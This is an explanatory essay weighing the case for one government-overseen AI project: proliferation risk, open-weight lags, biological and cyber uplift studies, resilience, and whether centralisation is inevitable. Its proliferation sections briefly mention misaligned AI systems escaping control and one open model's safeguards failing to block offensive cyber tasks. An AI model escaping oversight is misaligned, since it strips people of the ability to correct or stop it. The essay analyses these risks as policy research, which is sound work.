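# Centralised AI development under government oversight: the case for it and the conditions it requires

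## What centralised development means and who proposes it

Centralised AI development means having a single project train the most capable AI models, usually under close government control. Supporters propose it as a way to get safely through the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that could change the economy and the balance of power as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The usual example is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most cognitive work. A government that expects such systems soon and does not intend to stop them can either let several companies build them under binding rules or concentrate the work in one project and oversee that.

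The case for concentration starts from a worry about proliferation, the spread of dangerous AI capabilities to many holders. Capabilities spread when a developer releases a model, somebody steals it, or a rival works out how to build the same thing. Theft is simple in principle because a trained model consists of numbers, called weights, and whoever copies the weights has the model. A single project leaves fewer places to steal from and fewer people deciding what to release. It also gives one organisation, and the people who command it, a technology that nobody else has.

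### What counts as centralised

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), call development centralised when only one project does pre-training, the first and most compute-intensive stage of building a model, before developers adapt it for use. Under this narrow definition, safety rules that bind several developers do not count as centralisation, and neither does a licensing body that must approve each large training run. The definition suits their main worry, concentrated power, because a regulator overseeing five companies is in a very different position from a single project with sole control of the technology.

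Centralisation is also distinct from public ownership. A government can be deeply involved through defence contracts and public-private partnerships while several firms keep training models, and a single project could be run by a private consortium. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) treats government control as a spectrum, with a single project under direct state control at the far end.

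A single project also does not have to sell everything itself. Hadshar and Davidson sketch a version that does only pre-training and safety testing, and must share models close to its best with private companies, which fine-tune them and sell access. They also sketch an alternative with several projects, where a central body must approve any training run that would produce significantly more capable AI. The two might look much alike to a customer, but in the second, more than one project could build the next model, subject to that approval.

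The scope of "one project" also needs defining. Hadshar and Davidson consider a single *Western* project and assume that China would continue its own, perhaps faster. A centralised project would therefore still have a rival, and much would depend on its lead, which is how far ahead the leading project is of its nearest competitor, usually measured in months.

### Three strategies

In *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, Martin, Bullock and Katzke (2024) compare three broad plans that they find behind most advocacy on AI governance. Their preferred plan depends on how soon transformative AI arrives and how difficult alignment is, meaning how many new techniques developers need to make a very capable AI reliably do what they intend.

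In Cooperative Development (CD), several regulated developers keep developing AI, and they or their governments build defensive uses of it before dangerous capabilities spread, which supporters expect to happen eventually. Supporters want to extend careful developers' lead over careless ones and use the time to improve cyberdefence, protection against engineered pathogens and tools for checking whether other AI systems are aligned. CD works only if the offence–defence balance is not too bad, meaning that widely available technology does not make attack much easier than protection. It also needs regulation that reaches the real dangers and some good faith between the major powers. Martin and colleagues list Vitalik Buterin, Paul Christiano, Holden Karnofsky, Carl Shulman and the AI company Anthropic among the supporters, whose views differ a good deal. Buterin leaves most of the defensive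 work to private builders, while some versions of CD go as far as "soft nationalisation", with a few favoured developers working closely with the state.

Strategic Advantage (SA) is the strategy in which one nation or a small coalition, with strong government control, tries to build aligned advanced AI first and keep its lead. Its supporters think CD's assumptions are false. They argue that if AI favours attack, a head start for defenders will not protect anyone once the capabilities are everywhere, and that if rival states will race anyway, restraint only gives them the lead. Under SA, the state takes over the labs, formally or in effect, pays for enormous computing infrastructure and gathers the best researchers. It may also use export controls or cyber operations to hold rivals back. In its most ambitious form, the plan aims to give a government that remains accountable a decisive strategic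 advantage, meaning enough power to dominate all others. Martin and colleagues name Leopold Aschenbrenner and Samuel Hammond as the clearest proponents of this vision, and they see precursors of it at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. They also judge SA to carry the most intrinsic risk of the three strategies and to be very hard to back out of.

SA and centralisation overlap but are not the same. Martin and colleagues allow for "very few" companies under tight state control, so two nationalised labs that each did their own pre-training would count as SA but not as centralised in Hadshar and Davidson's sense.

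A Global Moratorium (GM) is an internationally enforced halt or slowdown of AI development above a set level of capability. States would cap the computing power used in training runs, or control sales of advanced chips, and use the time to research alignment and build institutions. The plan assumes that rivals can verify each other's compliance and that the evidence of danger will be strong enough to persuade them to sign. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the campaign group PauseAI support it, and the report *A Narrow Path* proposes a moratorium of twenty years. Martin and colleagues think GM is the hardest of the three to achieve and CD the easiest.

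### The proposals

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the case for a single project in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He imagines the leading labs merging, more or less voluntarily, into a joint venture with the cloud companies and the state, on terms like those the Pentagon has with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The military need not employ the researchers directly. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site, and allied democracies would join. Private companies would pursue civilian uses once the most dangerous period had passed.

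Aschenbrenner's argument relies heavily on security. He thinks a private company probably cannot protect its model weights from an all-out Chinese espionage effort, and that this alone nearly settles the matter. He also argues that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, would at first be the most powerful of weapons, and that a society that keeps its nuclear arsenal under elected government should not leave control of it to a chief executive. On safety, he doubts that competing labs would slow down together when they needed to, whereas a merged project could use part of its lead to proceed more carefully. He also wants a state strong enough to impose a non-proliferation regime on everyone else. Still, he says his main claim is about what will happen rather than what should, and he is not confident that a government project would be competent. He supports the forecast largely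 by analogy with Washington's sudden reaction to Covid in March 2020 and the slow start of the original Manhattan Project. Those cases bear on whether governments react late and then act on a huge scale, but they are weak evidence about whether what a government then builds would be safe, which he treats as an open question.

Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank in Washington, is harder to place. In *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) he asked the US government to compel OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind into a joint venture under the Department of Energy or another civilian agency. The venture would sort research into tiers, as biological laboratories do:

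- Green work, which uses or extends existing models, would go on undisturbed.
- Orange work, such as models somewhat stronger than GPT-4 (then the frontier), would require confidential disclosure, safety tests, outside audits and closed weights.
- Red work, the largest and riskiest training runs, could take place only in secured data centres that the government owned.

Hammond also wanted the state to spend several billion dollars on models too costly for any company to justify, so that researchers could study dangerous behaviour under controlled conditions years before it appeared in commercial models. For comparison, he estimated that GPT-4 cost no more than $200 million to train and that the original Manhattan Project cost $24 billion in present-day money. His proposal is only partly centralised by the narrow definition, because the companies would run their own red projects in government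 buildings alongside the shared ones.

Hammond's other writing explains why he cares about control and why he distrusts it. In *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays named after Hobbes's all-powerful state, he argues that if offensive capabilities spread faster than defences, frightened societies may end up under total surveillance. People who release everything in the name of freedom could then bring about the regime they most fear. Hammond does not want that regime, and in the second essay he looks for a path between it and anarchy. In the third he forecasts that, by default, the American state will fragment or shrink while private firms and gated cities take over its functions. His *Ninety-Five Theses on AI* move further from SA, arguing that creating a superintelligence is dangerous and destabilising however easy alignment turns out to be, and that two or three American companies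 with considerable freedom of action are driving the race to build one. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) warns of both a "despotic Leviathan" and an "absent" one. (Bullock is also a co-author of the three-strategy comparison.) Hammond supports a strong state role in the riskiest research, but it is a stretch to count him as a supporter of a race for dominance.

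The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission brought the idea to Congress in November 2024. Its mandate, according to its *2024 Executive Summary*, is to report on the national security implications of trade and economic ties with China. In the first item of the *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024), the Commission asks Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for racing to AGI, which it defines as systems that equal or exceed humans in every cognitive domain and surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. It proposes multiyear contracting authority and funding for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also proposes a "DX rating", the Defense Department's top priority grade, for items in the AI supply chain, so that suppliers fill those orders before others.

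Neither measure would merge companies, and the contracts are for more than one of them. The recommendation contains no condition about alignment or safety, and is in substance a plan to race with public money. Like SA, it aims to arrive first, but it leaves out the single project and the oversight. The name is still used, however. In March 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the global AI race the "new Manhattan Project", and technology leaders, including the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned against such a push, as reported in Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against 'Manhattan Project' race for AI superintelligence* (2025).

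### The argument in premises

Aschenbrenner, Hammond and the Commission all mix forecast with recommendation, which makes their arguments awkward to test. Martin and colleagues state the case more usefully in an exchange with a critic beneath their analysis. The critic had objected that SA speeds up an arms race, and that it makes sense only for someone who is confident of several things at once: that alignment is easy, that their side will win, and that their side's victory is better than the other's. The authors accepted part of this list and changed the rest. Their version comes to four premises:

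1. The spread of transformative AI to many actors, some of them malicious, is worse than control of it by one actor.
2. Alignment is, with high probability, easy or moderately difficult.
3. The project can expect to win the race.
4. The race would probably happen anyway, whatever the project's supporters recommend.

If all four premises hold, a single overseen project is safer than letting the same capabilities spread. The argument needs all four. If the second is false, the project builds something it cannot control, so winning the race does not help. If the third is false, the project speeds up a race and then loses it. If the fourth is false, the project starts a race that the world could have avoided. If each of the last three premises has an 80 per cent probability and they are independent, the chance that all three hold is only about 51 per cent. They are surely not independent, but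 the calculation shows how confident someone must be in the premises to accept the conclusion.

The list no longer includes the critic's condition about the better winner. Martin and colleagues think that American control, under the extensive government oversight SA assumes, would be better than control by the Chinese Communist Party, but they say this alone is far from enough to justify SA. They compare control by one holder, whoever that is, with control by many. Taken literally, the first premise would support a Chinese project with a secure lead as much as an American one. Aschenbrenner could not accept that, because his whole case depends on the democracies developing advanced AI first.

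"Alignment" in the second premise also has a narrow meaning. It refers to intent alignment, which means that the AI does what its operator wants, whether or not that is good for others. A project could satisfy the last three premises and still give its government an obedient tool of repression. That possibility belongs in the first premise, among the risks of control by one actor. The words "with high probability" matter as well. Martin and colleagues conceded to the critic that their comparison treats alignment difficulty and timing as known, and that a moratorium would probably look better if the comparison allowed for uncertainty about both.

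### Inevitable, or unsafe

One general objection is that assessing the case for centralisation is pointless, because centralisation is coming and people can influence only how good it is. Aschenbrenner holds roughly this view and concludes that starting early is better than starting late. Hadshar and Davidson agree that if a single project is inevitable, people should work early for a good version of it. But they do not think it is inevitable, because rising training costs may reduce the number of projects without reducing it to one, and a government that wants to be heavily involved has other ways to do so.

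Other critics say that a centralised project would itself be unsafe. Officials trying to beat a rival might discard safety standards, a single failure or theft would leave no comparable project to fall back on, and the people in charge might keep the power they gained. Some who take the idea of a single project seriously share part of this concern. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes seven safeguards and warns that, without enough caution and security, such a project could damage national security more than the status quo does. Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that centralisation is probably net harmful because it concentrates power, but they have little confidence in this view and think that whether either arrangement is done well or badly matters more than the number of projects.

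## How dangerous it is for advanced AI to spread

The first premise of the case for centralisation is that many holders of transformative AI are more dangerous than one. Supporters argue that some capabilities help attackers more than they help defenders, and that among many holders, a few will be malicious or careless. They add that one failure could be permanent, since nobody can recall an engineered pathogen once it is spreading, or count on regaining control of an AI system that has escaped.

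The argument that letting advanced AI spread is dangerous fails if any of its steps is false. If a technology favours defence, wide access helps defenders more than attackers. If societies can recover from AI failures, they can let people use the technology and learn from the damage, as they did with cars and computer viruses.

The offence–defence balance differs from field to field. In software, a defender who finds a flaw first can release a fix to every user, but an attacker needs only one machine that nobody has updated. In biology, an attacker needs one success, while defenders have to protect whole populations with vaccines and equipment that take months or years to produce. But the attacker also needs materials and laboratory skill, and governments can control access to some of the materials. So the balance depends partly on policy and on how much defenders have prepared.

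### Drawing from the urn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its general form in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (a mixture of good and harm). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Bostrom hypothesises that continued invention will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves its present "semi-anarchic" condition. In this condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, no authority can solve the hardest coordination problems between states, and human motives vary so widely that some people would use a destructive technology even at their own cost.

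Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". Luckily, a nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which only large organisations can make. If people could have made one with a microwave oven and some sand, he argues, cities could hardly have survived without extreme surveillance. He does not claim to know that his vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

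One reply to Hadshar and Davidson's essay on a single Western project applies the urn to AI. Each attempt to build AGI is another draw. Some balls are aligned AIs and others are misaligned, and the proportion depends partly on how good alignment research is. More projects mean more draws, and since one bad draw could be catastrophic, the world should want few projects and control them closely. The reply identifies the danger of a single bad draw as the key claim. It implies that offence has such an advantage over defence that one misaligned system could do irreparable damage even if everyone else had aligned systems of similar strength.

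In Bostrom's urn, each ball is a technology, and a black ball such as easily made nuclear weapons is deadly because the knowledge spreads after the invention, however few inventors there were. In the reply's urn, each project draws its own ball, so the number of projects matters a great deal. Merging laboratories reduces the number of draws from the reply's urn but does much less about the danger in Bostrom's. A model that let any novice build a pathogen would be a black ball as soon as that capability got out, even if the only AI project on Earth had trained it.

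### The risk from many holders

Suppose that each of n holders has an independent probability p of causing a catastrophe during some dangerous period. The chance that all of them get through it safely is (1−p)^n, so the total risk is 1−(1−p)^n. Nobody has measured p, and these values are only illustrations:

| Holders | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 22.6% |
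| 20 | 2.0% | 18.2% | 64.2% |

When each holder of advanced AI poses the same small risk, the total risk is close to that risk multiplied by the number of holders, so cutting the number of holders from five to one removes roughly four fifths of the total.

The risk depends largely on who counts as a holder. Five companies that keep their models on their own servers count as five holders, at least for accidents in development. If one of them publishes its weights, everyone who downloads them is a holder too. If ten thousand people each have an independent one in ten thousand chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one of them does is 63 per cent. A government can prevent this spread by banning the release of dangerous models, which keeps the number of holders at five without merging the companies. The specific benefit of centralisation is that it reduces the number from five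 to one.

The formula also treats holders' risks as independent, but they are not, because leading developers hire from the same pool of researchers and use similar training methods. Suppose half of each holder's 1 per cent risk comes from a common flaw that would affect all of them or none. The combined risk from five holders is then about 3.0 per cent instead of 4.9. If the entire 1 per cent came from the common flaw, five holders would be no more dangerous than one. Competition, by contrast, raises the combined risk. If racing leads all five to cut corners and p rises to 2 per cent, their combined risk is 9.6 per cent.

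The formula also leaves out defence. Other holders can use their own AI to find a software flaw before an attacker does, or to design a vaccine. If they stop half of all would-be catastrophes, five holders who each pose a 1 per cent risk pose a combined risk of about 2.5 per cent.

Finally, a single project also carries risks, from accidents and from abuse by whoever commands it. Replacing five holders with one reduces the overall risk only if those risks together stay below 4.9 per cent. If the project is as accident-prone as one of the five companies, that leaves about 3.9 per cent for abuse, or only about 2 per cent with the half-shared flaw. Someone who puts the chance of abuse at 5 per cent should therefore reject the merger on the basic figures, but accept it if the alternative is five racing companies with a combined risk of 9.6 per cent. A foreign project that carries on regardless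 adds the same risk to both sides of the comparison, so it affects the result only if centralisation changes its behaviour. Small changes in these guesses reverse the answer, so the calculation is more useful for finding out which assumption someone's view depends on than for deciding whether to centralise.

### How fast capabilities spread

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, are the most visible way capabilities spread. Nobody can undo a release. Hosting platforms can take a model down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as a real barrier to casual misusers, but copies survive elsewhere. A developer who later finds a flaw also cannot make users install the fix.

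Open-weight models follow the frontier closely. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long ago a publicly available proprietary model had first reached each open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research institute Epoch AI, which tracks such measurements in *Open-weight models*, put the average lag at around three months in October 2025 and at four months in May 2026, so the gap has not been closing on this overall measure.

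*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. The private figure is probably the better guide to what a model can do on an unfamiliar task, because developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen.

For the argument about proliferation, how far open models lag in dangerous skills matters more than their average lag. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag in cyber skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). It found that the leading open models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated the cyber lag at six to seven months.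 But AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open models will match the large jumps that the closed models Mythos Preview, from Anthropic, and GPT-5.5, from OpenAI, made in April 2026.

An earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, gives some reason for that caution. By Raschka's general measure, it was only 95 days behind at launch. But it trailed the leading US models by a wide margin when AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested it on offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In the same tests, its safeguards did not block such work at all.

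All these figures count from public release. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, as Raschka points out, in which case the gap between the strongest AI in existence and the strongest AI anyone can download is larger. Defenders benefit from the extra time only if the company tells them what is coming.

### How fast capabilities get cheaper

A capability also spreads because its price falls. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) found that the cost of using AI models of a given quality fell by about 70 per cent a year between February 2024 and October 2026. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which tracked the cheapest models at each level of performance, found that prices fell faster, by around five- to tenfold a year. Its estimates ranged from 1.7-fold for the weakest models on a hard science test to 31-fold for the strongest.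 An older analysis by Epoch AI found that prices fell between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the performance milestone.

AISI found a large drop in cost in its cyber tests. On tasks that both models always solved, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at list prices, while DeepSeek's open V4-Pro, released five months later, cost 28 cents. In August 2025, Epoch AI also found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less.

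Besides the cost of running a model, the cost of training one to a given standard also falls, because developers find more efficient methods. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates that the computing power needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If the price of computing stays the same, a training run that needs $1 billion of computing today would need about $37 million after three years at the low end of that range, and less than $5,000 at the high end. The range is very wide, but even at the low end, a capability that only a giant project can afford now is within reach of a mid-sized company a few years later. Regulators who track large computing clusters would by then have to track small ones too.

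### What AI adds to an attack

The danger of this spread depends on what a malicious person can do with the models, and tests suggest they could do quite a lot. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models outperform PhD-level experts on open-ended questions in biology and chemistry and on troubleshooting laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices attempted biosecurity-related problems at a computer, some with up to 13 hours to work. Those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts, who had only the internet, on three of the four tests with an expert baseline. The models often did better still on their own, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

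Work in a real laboratory gave a different result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and Mathiowetz, 2026) reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, in which 153 novices attempted tasks that together stand in for laboratory work with viruses. Only 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group completed the workflow, and the group with AI did not differ significantly. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, which the researchers count as a modest benefit. So few people finished that a trial of this size could easily miss a moderate effect.

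In a trial of mid-2025 models, LLMs did not uplift novices doing laboratory work. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reanalysed the participants' transcripts and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 do better on the same points, so the trial is weak evidence about the models people use now, though it is good evidence about the earlier ones. The result would be more reassuring about proliferation if the popular explanation accounted for it, which is that laboratory work needs tacit knowledge, the feel for a procedure that people get only by practising it. A chatbot cannot supply that knowledge.

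The cyber evidence is more direct, because a simulated network is closer to a real one than a biology quiz is to a laboratory. According to AISI, models in 2023 could do the work of an apprentice with less than a year's experience, and in 2025 they began to complete tasks that typically need ten years or more. In longer simulated attacks, the best open model of June 2026 got about as far as a leading closed model of November 2025. AISI notes that these networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there does not mean a model would succeed against a well-protected company, though it may be a better guide to attacks on a badly protected one.

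### Resilience instead of restriction

Many writers accept that AI will help attackers but still think restriction is the wrong main response. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argued that controlling which systems exist and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. They urged governments to also improve society's ability to cope with advanced AI.

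Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that restricting access to an AI capability gets harder over time. Reaching the frontier costs more every year, so few organisations can do it and governments can watch them. But once somebody has achieved a particular capability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid, achieving it again gets cheaper every year. Toner compares this to a nuclear bomb that needs less uranium each year. Because soil contains traces of uranium, inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, and control would become more invasive and less effective.

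Toner instead proposes using the "adaptation buffer", her term for the limited time between a clear sign that a capability is coming and its general availability. Governments could use this time to help operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, to screen orders for synthetic DNA, and to fund vaccines that work against many pathogens. She also supports modest delays in open release and better forecasting, because both lengthen the buffer. She rejects plans to keep a fixed capability away from everyone indefinitely.

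Her distinction complicates the case for centralisation. A single project can control the frontier and determine who reaches a capability first, but a few years later other people can reach it with far fewer resources, unless the project's government also stops them.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, propose resilience as their overarching answer to catastrophic risk in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) and defend it in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), both published by Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that nuclear non-proliferation was enormously costly and worked as well as it did because weapons depend on enriched uranium, whereas AI has no such bottleneck. If restriction delays the spread of a capability by only a few months, in their view, the urgent task is to prepare for when it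 is everywhere. A longer delay would require governments to restrict open models, then access to commercial ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers, and Narayanan and Kapoor ask supporters of restriction to say where they would stop. They also think the approach is brittle, because one breakthrough that makes training cheaper could defeat it and leave a society that had relied on it with few other defences.

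Their best historical evidence comes from computer security. Automated tools have been better than unaided humans at finding software flaws for years, and anyone could download them. Defenders used them more effectively, partly because they had better access to their own systems. When worms began to spread across the internet, people responded with better browsers, faster patching and rewards for reporting flaws, and nobody restricted access to computers. The US government did try to restrict encryption software, arguing that criminals would use it. Courts and later administrations undid those rules, and encryption became the foundation of online banking and shopping. In biology, the two authors want controls at later stages, on materials and synthesis orders, which would also help against attackers who never used AI.

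Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum and a leading advocate of decentralisation, calls his version of the idea "d/acc", for defensive or decentralised acceleration. He wants people to speed up protective technologies, such as secure software, clean indoor air and better tools for checking information, and he does not want a central authority to decide who is trustworthy enough to hold AI. But he does not rely on defence alone, and has also proposed hardware controls that could cut the world's available computing power by 90 per cent or more for a year or two at a critical moment.

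Anton Leicht, in *The New AI Policy Frontier*, places such ideas in a wider movement. He says earlier AI policy assumed a few powerful systems under central control and tried to make them safe, while a newer school questions central control. Its members want AI that strengthens individual workers, economic rules that preserve people's bargaining power, and institutions through which citizens can still be heard. This programme mainly addresses disempowerment, and only indirectly pathogens or cyberattacks. Leicht partly agrees with critics who say it offers no plan against catastrophe comparable to robust alignment, but he argues that catastrophes often involve a breakdown of institutions at some point, so protecting institutions helps. He also expects governments to resist giving up a means of control, especially while rivals keep theirs.

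Restricting AI may also compete with resilience for money and attention. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that American officials responding to Anthropic's Mythos model concentrate on keeping it out of the wrong hands and neglect the weak infrastructure that makes such models dangerous.

### Releasing models in tiers

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes a middle way between publishing every model and locking every model up, in which a model's openness depends on its demonstrated safety. Most models could stay fully open. Developers would let only vetted researchers download models above a danger threshold, as some biomedical databases do with patient data, or let people experiment with them in a closed environment without access to the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any degree of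 openness.

The proposed tiered system keeps most of the considerable benefits of openness. People can run an open model privately, adapt it, and study it in ways a company's interface does not allow. But all developers would have to follow the same rules. Özcan and colleagues describe how Anthropic warned in 2025 that its model Opus 4 might carry high risks of helping with weapons, while DeepSeek published an open model that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks were not tests of weapons risk, so DeepSeek's model may not have posed the same danger. If it did, Anthropic's caution achieved little. Both a tiered system and a single project meant to prevent proliferation need international agreement to work for long.

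### Whether defences arrive in time

The main reply to all of this is that resilience takes a long time to build. Four to seven months is a short time to prepare a whole economy for a new kind of cyberattack, and the schools, hospitals and power grids that Kapoor and Narayanan identify as badly defended are the least likely to manage it. Security fixes can also help attackers by revealing the flaws they repair. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that an open model had turned published fixes for a widely used browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

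Advocates of resilience concede much of this. Toner is not optimistic about society's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years, and she doubts that adaptation would work well against AI systems that escape control. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that early internet worms completely upset the balance for a while, and that fifteen-year-olds brought down major websites. They also think the US government is bad at the patient work across many agencies that resilience requires.

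Society survived those years because people could repair the damage, for example by bringing a website back online. The computer security record is therefore good evidence about repairable harms but much weaker evidence about a pandemic, where the first failure might kill millions. The reply is strongest in biology, where the laboratory evidence is also the most out of date.

Defences against advanced AI are slow to build, which is a reason to delay its spread, but centralisation is only one way to do that. Rules on release, or early access for defenders, can provide some of the same extra time. Anthropic's Project Glasswing already does this on a small scale by giving selected organisations a powerful closed model to secure their software. Centralisation helps further only if it holds capabilities back for longer than such measures would and someone uses the time to build defences. That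 may not happen, because the government running the project would be the same one that has been slow to build them.

### What an assessor should measure

An assessor needs separate answers for each dangerous capability, since a country may be nearly ready for one and helpless against another. The useful quantities are these:

- The lag for that capability, on private tests, counted from the day a developer first had it internally. General benchmarks can mislead, as they did with Kimi K3.
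- What an open model can do after a determined user has retrained it. In OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025), the company fine-tuned its own open model for harmful biology and cyber tasks and compared the result with other models. Anyone can download the weights and do the same, so this is a better measure than the behaviour of the model as released.
- How much current models help people with physical work, compared with a group that has only the internet. Trials need repeating with each generation, and they need enough participants to detect a moderate effect.
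- How long defenders take to install a patch, screen an order or produce a vaccine. If that is shorter than the lag, further restriction buys little. If it is longer, each extra month is worth something.
- How many months a merger would add beyond what release rules can achieve, and which holders would remain outside it.
- The single project's own risks of accident and abuse, set against the combined risk of the developers it replaces, after allowing for the flaws they share.

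The last two are the hardest to estimate, and no benchmark measures them. An assessor with good figures for the first four and only guesses for the last two has a case for controlling the spread of particular capabilities, but not yet for a single project.

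## Whether centralisation will happen anyway

An assessor should settle whether centralisation is inevitable before looking at the other conditions, because if it is, the only choice left is what form the project takes. Even if an AI race is inevitable, centralisation may not be, because two countries could race for years with several companies on each side.

Hadshar and Davidson, of Forethought, examine three arguments that centralisation is inevitable, based on economies of scale, a runaway lead and government involvement. They use "centralising" to mean either merging all existing projects or shutting down all but the leading one. They think either would require substantial US government involvement, so their question is about government decisions as well as market forces.

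### Economies of scale

Each generation of models needs more chips and electricity than the last, so eventually only one organisation may be able to pay for them. Hadshar and Davidson test this by comparing revenue with training costs. Suppose AGI would earn total revenue R and cost C to train. Two projects that split the revenue equally would each earn R/2, so both would cover their training costs if R is more than 2C. By the same reasoning, the market has room for about R/C projects.

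Competition makes the test harder to pass because it lowers prices. If AGI would bring in $300 billion and cost $100 billion to train, three projects could break even. If competition between them cut total revenue to $150 billion, only one could. Revenue also has to cover the cost of running the models for customers, and a newcomer may expect much less than an equal share. But a project that fails the test can still survive for years if a rich parent company or patient investors fund its losses.

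Hadshar and Davidson add that a free market may sustain two projects even where one would be cheaper, and that competition may produce enough innovation to justify the duplicated spending. Antitrust law also works against monopoly. The evidence so far supports them. Training costs have risen for years, yet in December 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still train their own frontier models.

Poor revenue could also lead to public ownership. Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the state could align the two companies' models to democratic values instead of profit. A government that took over both companies would have to decide whether to merge them.

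### A runaway lead

Another argument is that one project will pull away from the rest. Once AI can do AI research, the leading project can use its models to build better models, which speed up the research again. A lead of a few months could then grow into a decisive strategic advantage, even if other projects still existed. Davidson tends to define such an advantage as indefinite control of more than 99 per cent of economic output.

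Hadshar and Davidson take this risk very seriously but think governments could prevent it. Outsiders could oversee how the leader trains and uses its models. The government could make the leader sell cheap access to models close to its best, so that it cannot hoard their abilities. It could also make the leader sell rival projects the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computation of its best one. ("Effective" means that better algorithms count as extra computation.)

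The weight-sharing rule limits the gap in effective computation to about tenfold, however fast progress is. If the leader's effective computation grows tenfold a year, its rivals are at most about a year behind. If automated research raises that to tenfold a month, they are at most about a month behind. A tenfold gap might still be decisive if it separated human-level AI from something much stronger. The rule also increases the risk of proliferation, because each buyer of the weights is another place they could be stolen from.

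Hadshar and Davidson believe that such measures, if implemented well, could make a decisive advantage very unlikely, though the leader would remain hugely powerful. This is a good answer to the claim that a runaway lead is inevitable, but it does not show that a government would act before the company became too powerful to compel. Anyone who wants a single project because the state would oversee it has particular reason to worry about this route, since a private company would have the power first and oversight would come later, if at all.

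### Government involvement

The argument from national security is that a technology with such military importance will end up under state control. Cheng and Katzke (2024), in *Soft Nationalization*, agree that government control will grow, but expect this to happen gradually. They describe thirteen sets of policy levers, including monitoring labs' daily operations, restricting their customers, controlling key staff, allocating computing power and buying shares. They think some combination of these would satisfy the government in nearly all scenarios, and that it would turn to total nationalisation only as a last resort.

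They point out that the AI industry had more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of participants when they wrote, unlike nuclear research in the 1940s. The AI labs at Microsoft, Google and Meta are closely integrated with the rest of those companies, so taking only the labs would disrupt the owners' long-term plans and destroy shareholder value. American policymakers have also preferred private provision since the 1980s.

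A reader commented on the essay that these reasons treat AI as a normal technology, and that a government frightened enough of superintelligence would get around the legal and financial obstacles. One of the authors answered that owning a lab adds little if the government already controls the uses it cares about. Officials would need time, perhaps three to five years, to become as concerned as AI researchers are, and they would try lighter measures in the meantime.

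Much therefore depends on how quickly officials become alarmed. If alarm grows slowly, the lighter measures will already be in place and may remove the reason for a merger. A sudden shock would leave less time for them, but also for organising an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

*An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, argues that the need for government control depends on what kind of technology AGI turns out to be. If it is "intelligence on tap", an input to thousands of products, a government can protect its military secrets without controlling everyone who produces the intelligence, just as it can protect a missile design without owning the steel industry. This argument is convincing for products that need a lot of other secret work, but less so for a model that can find and exploit software flaws by itself, because whoever has the weights then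 has most of the weapon.

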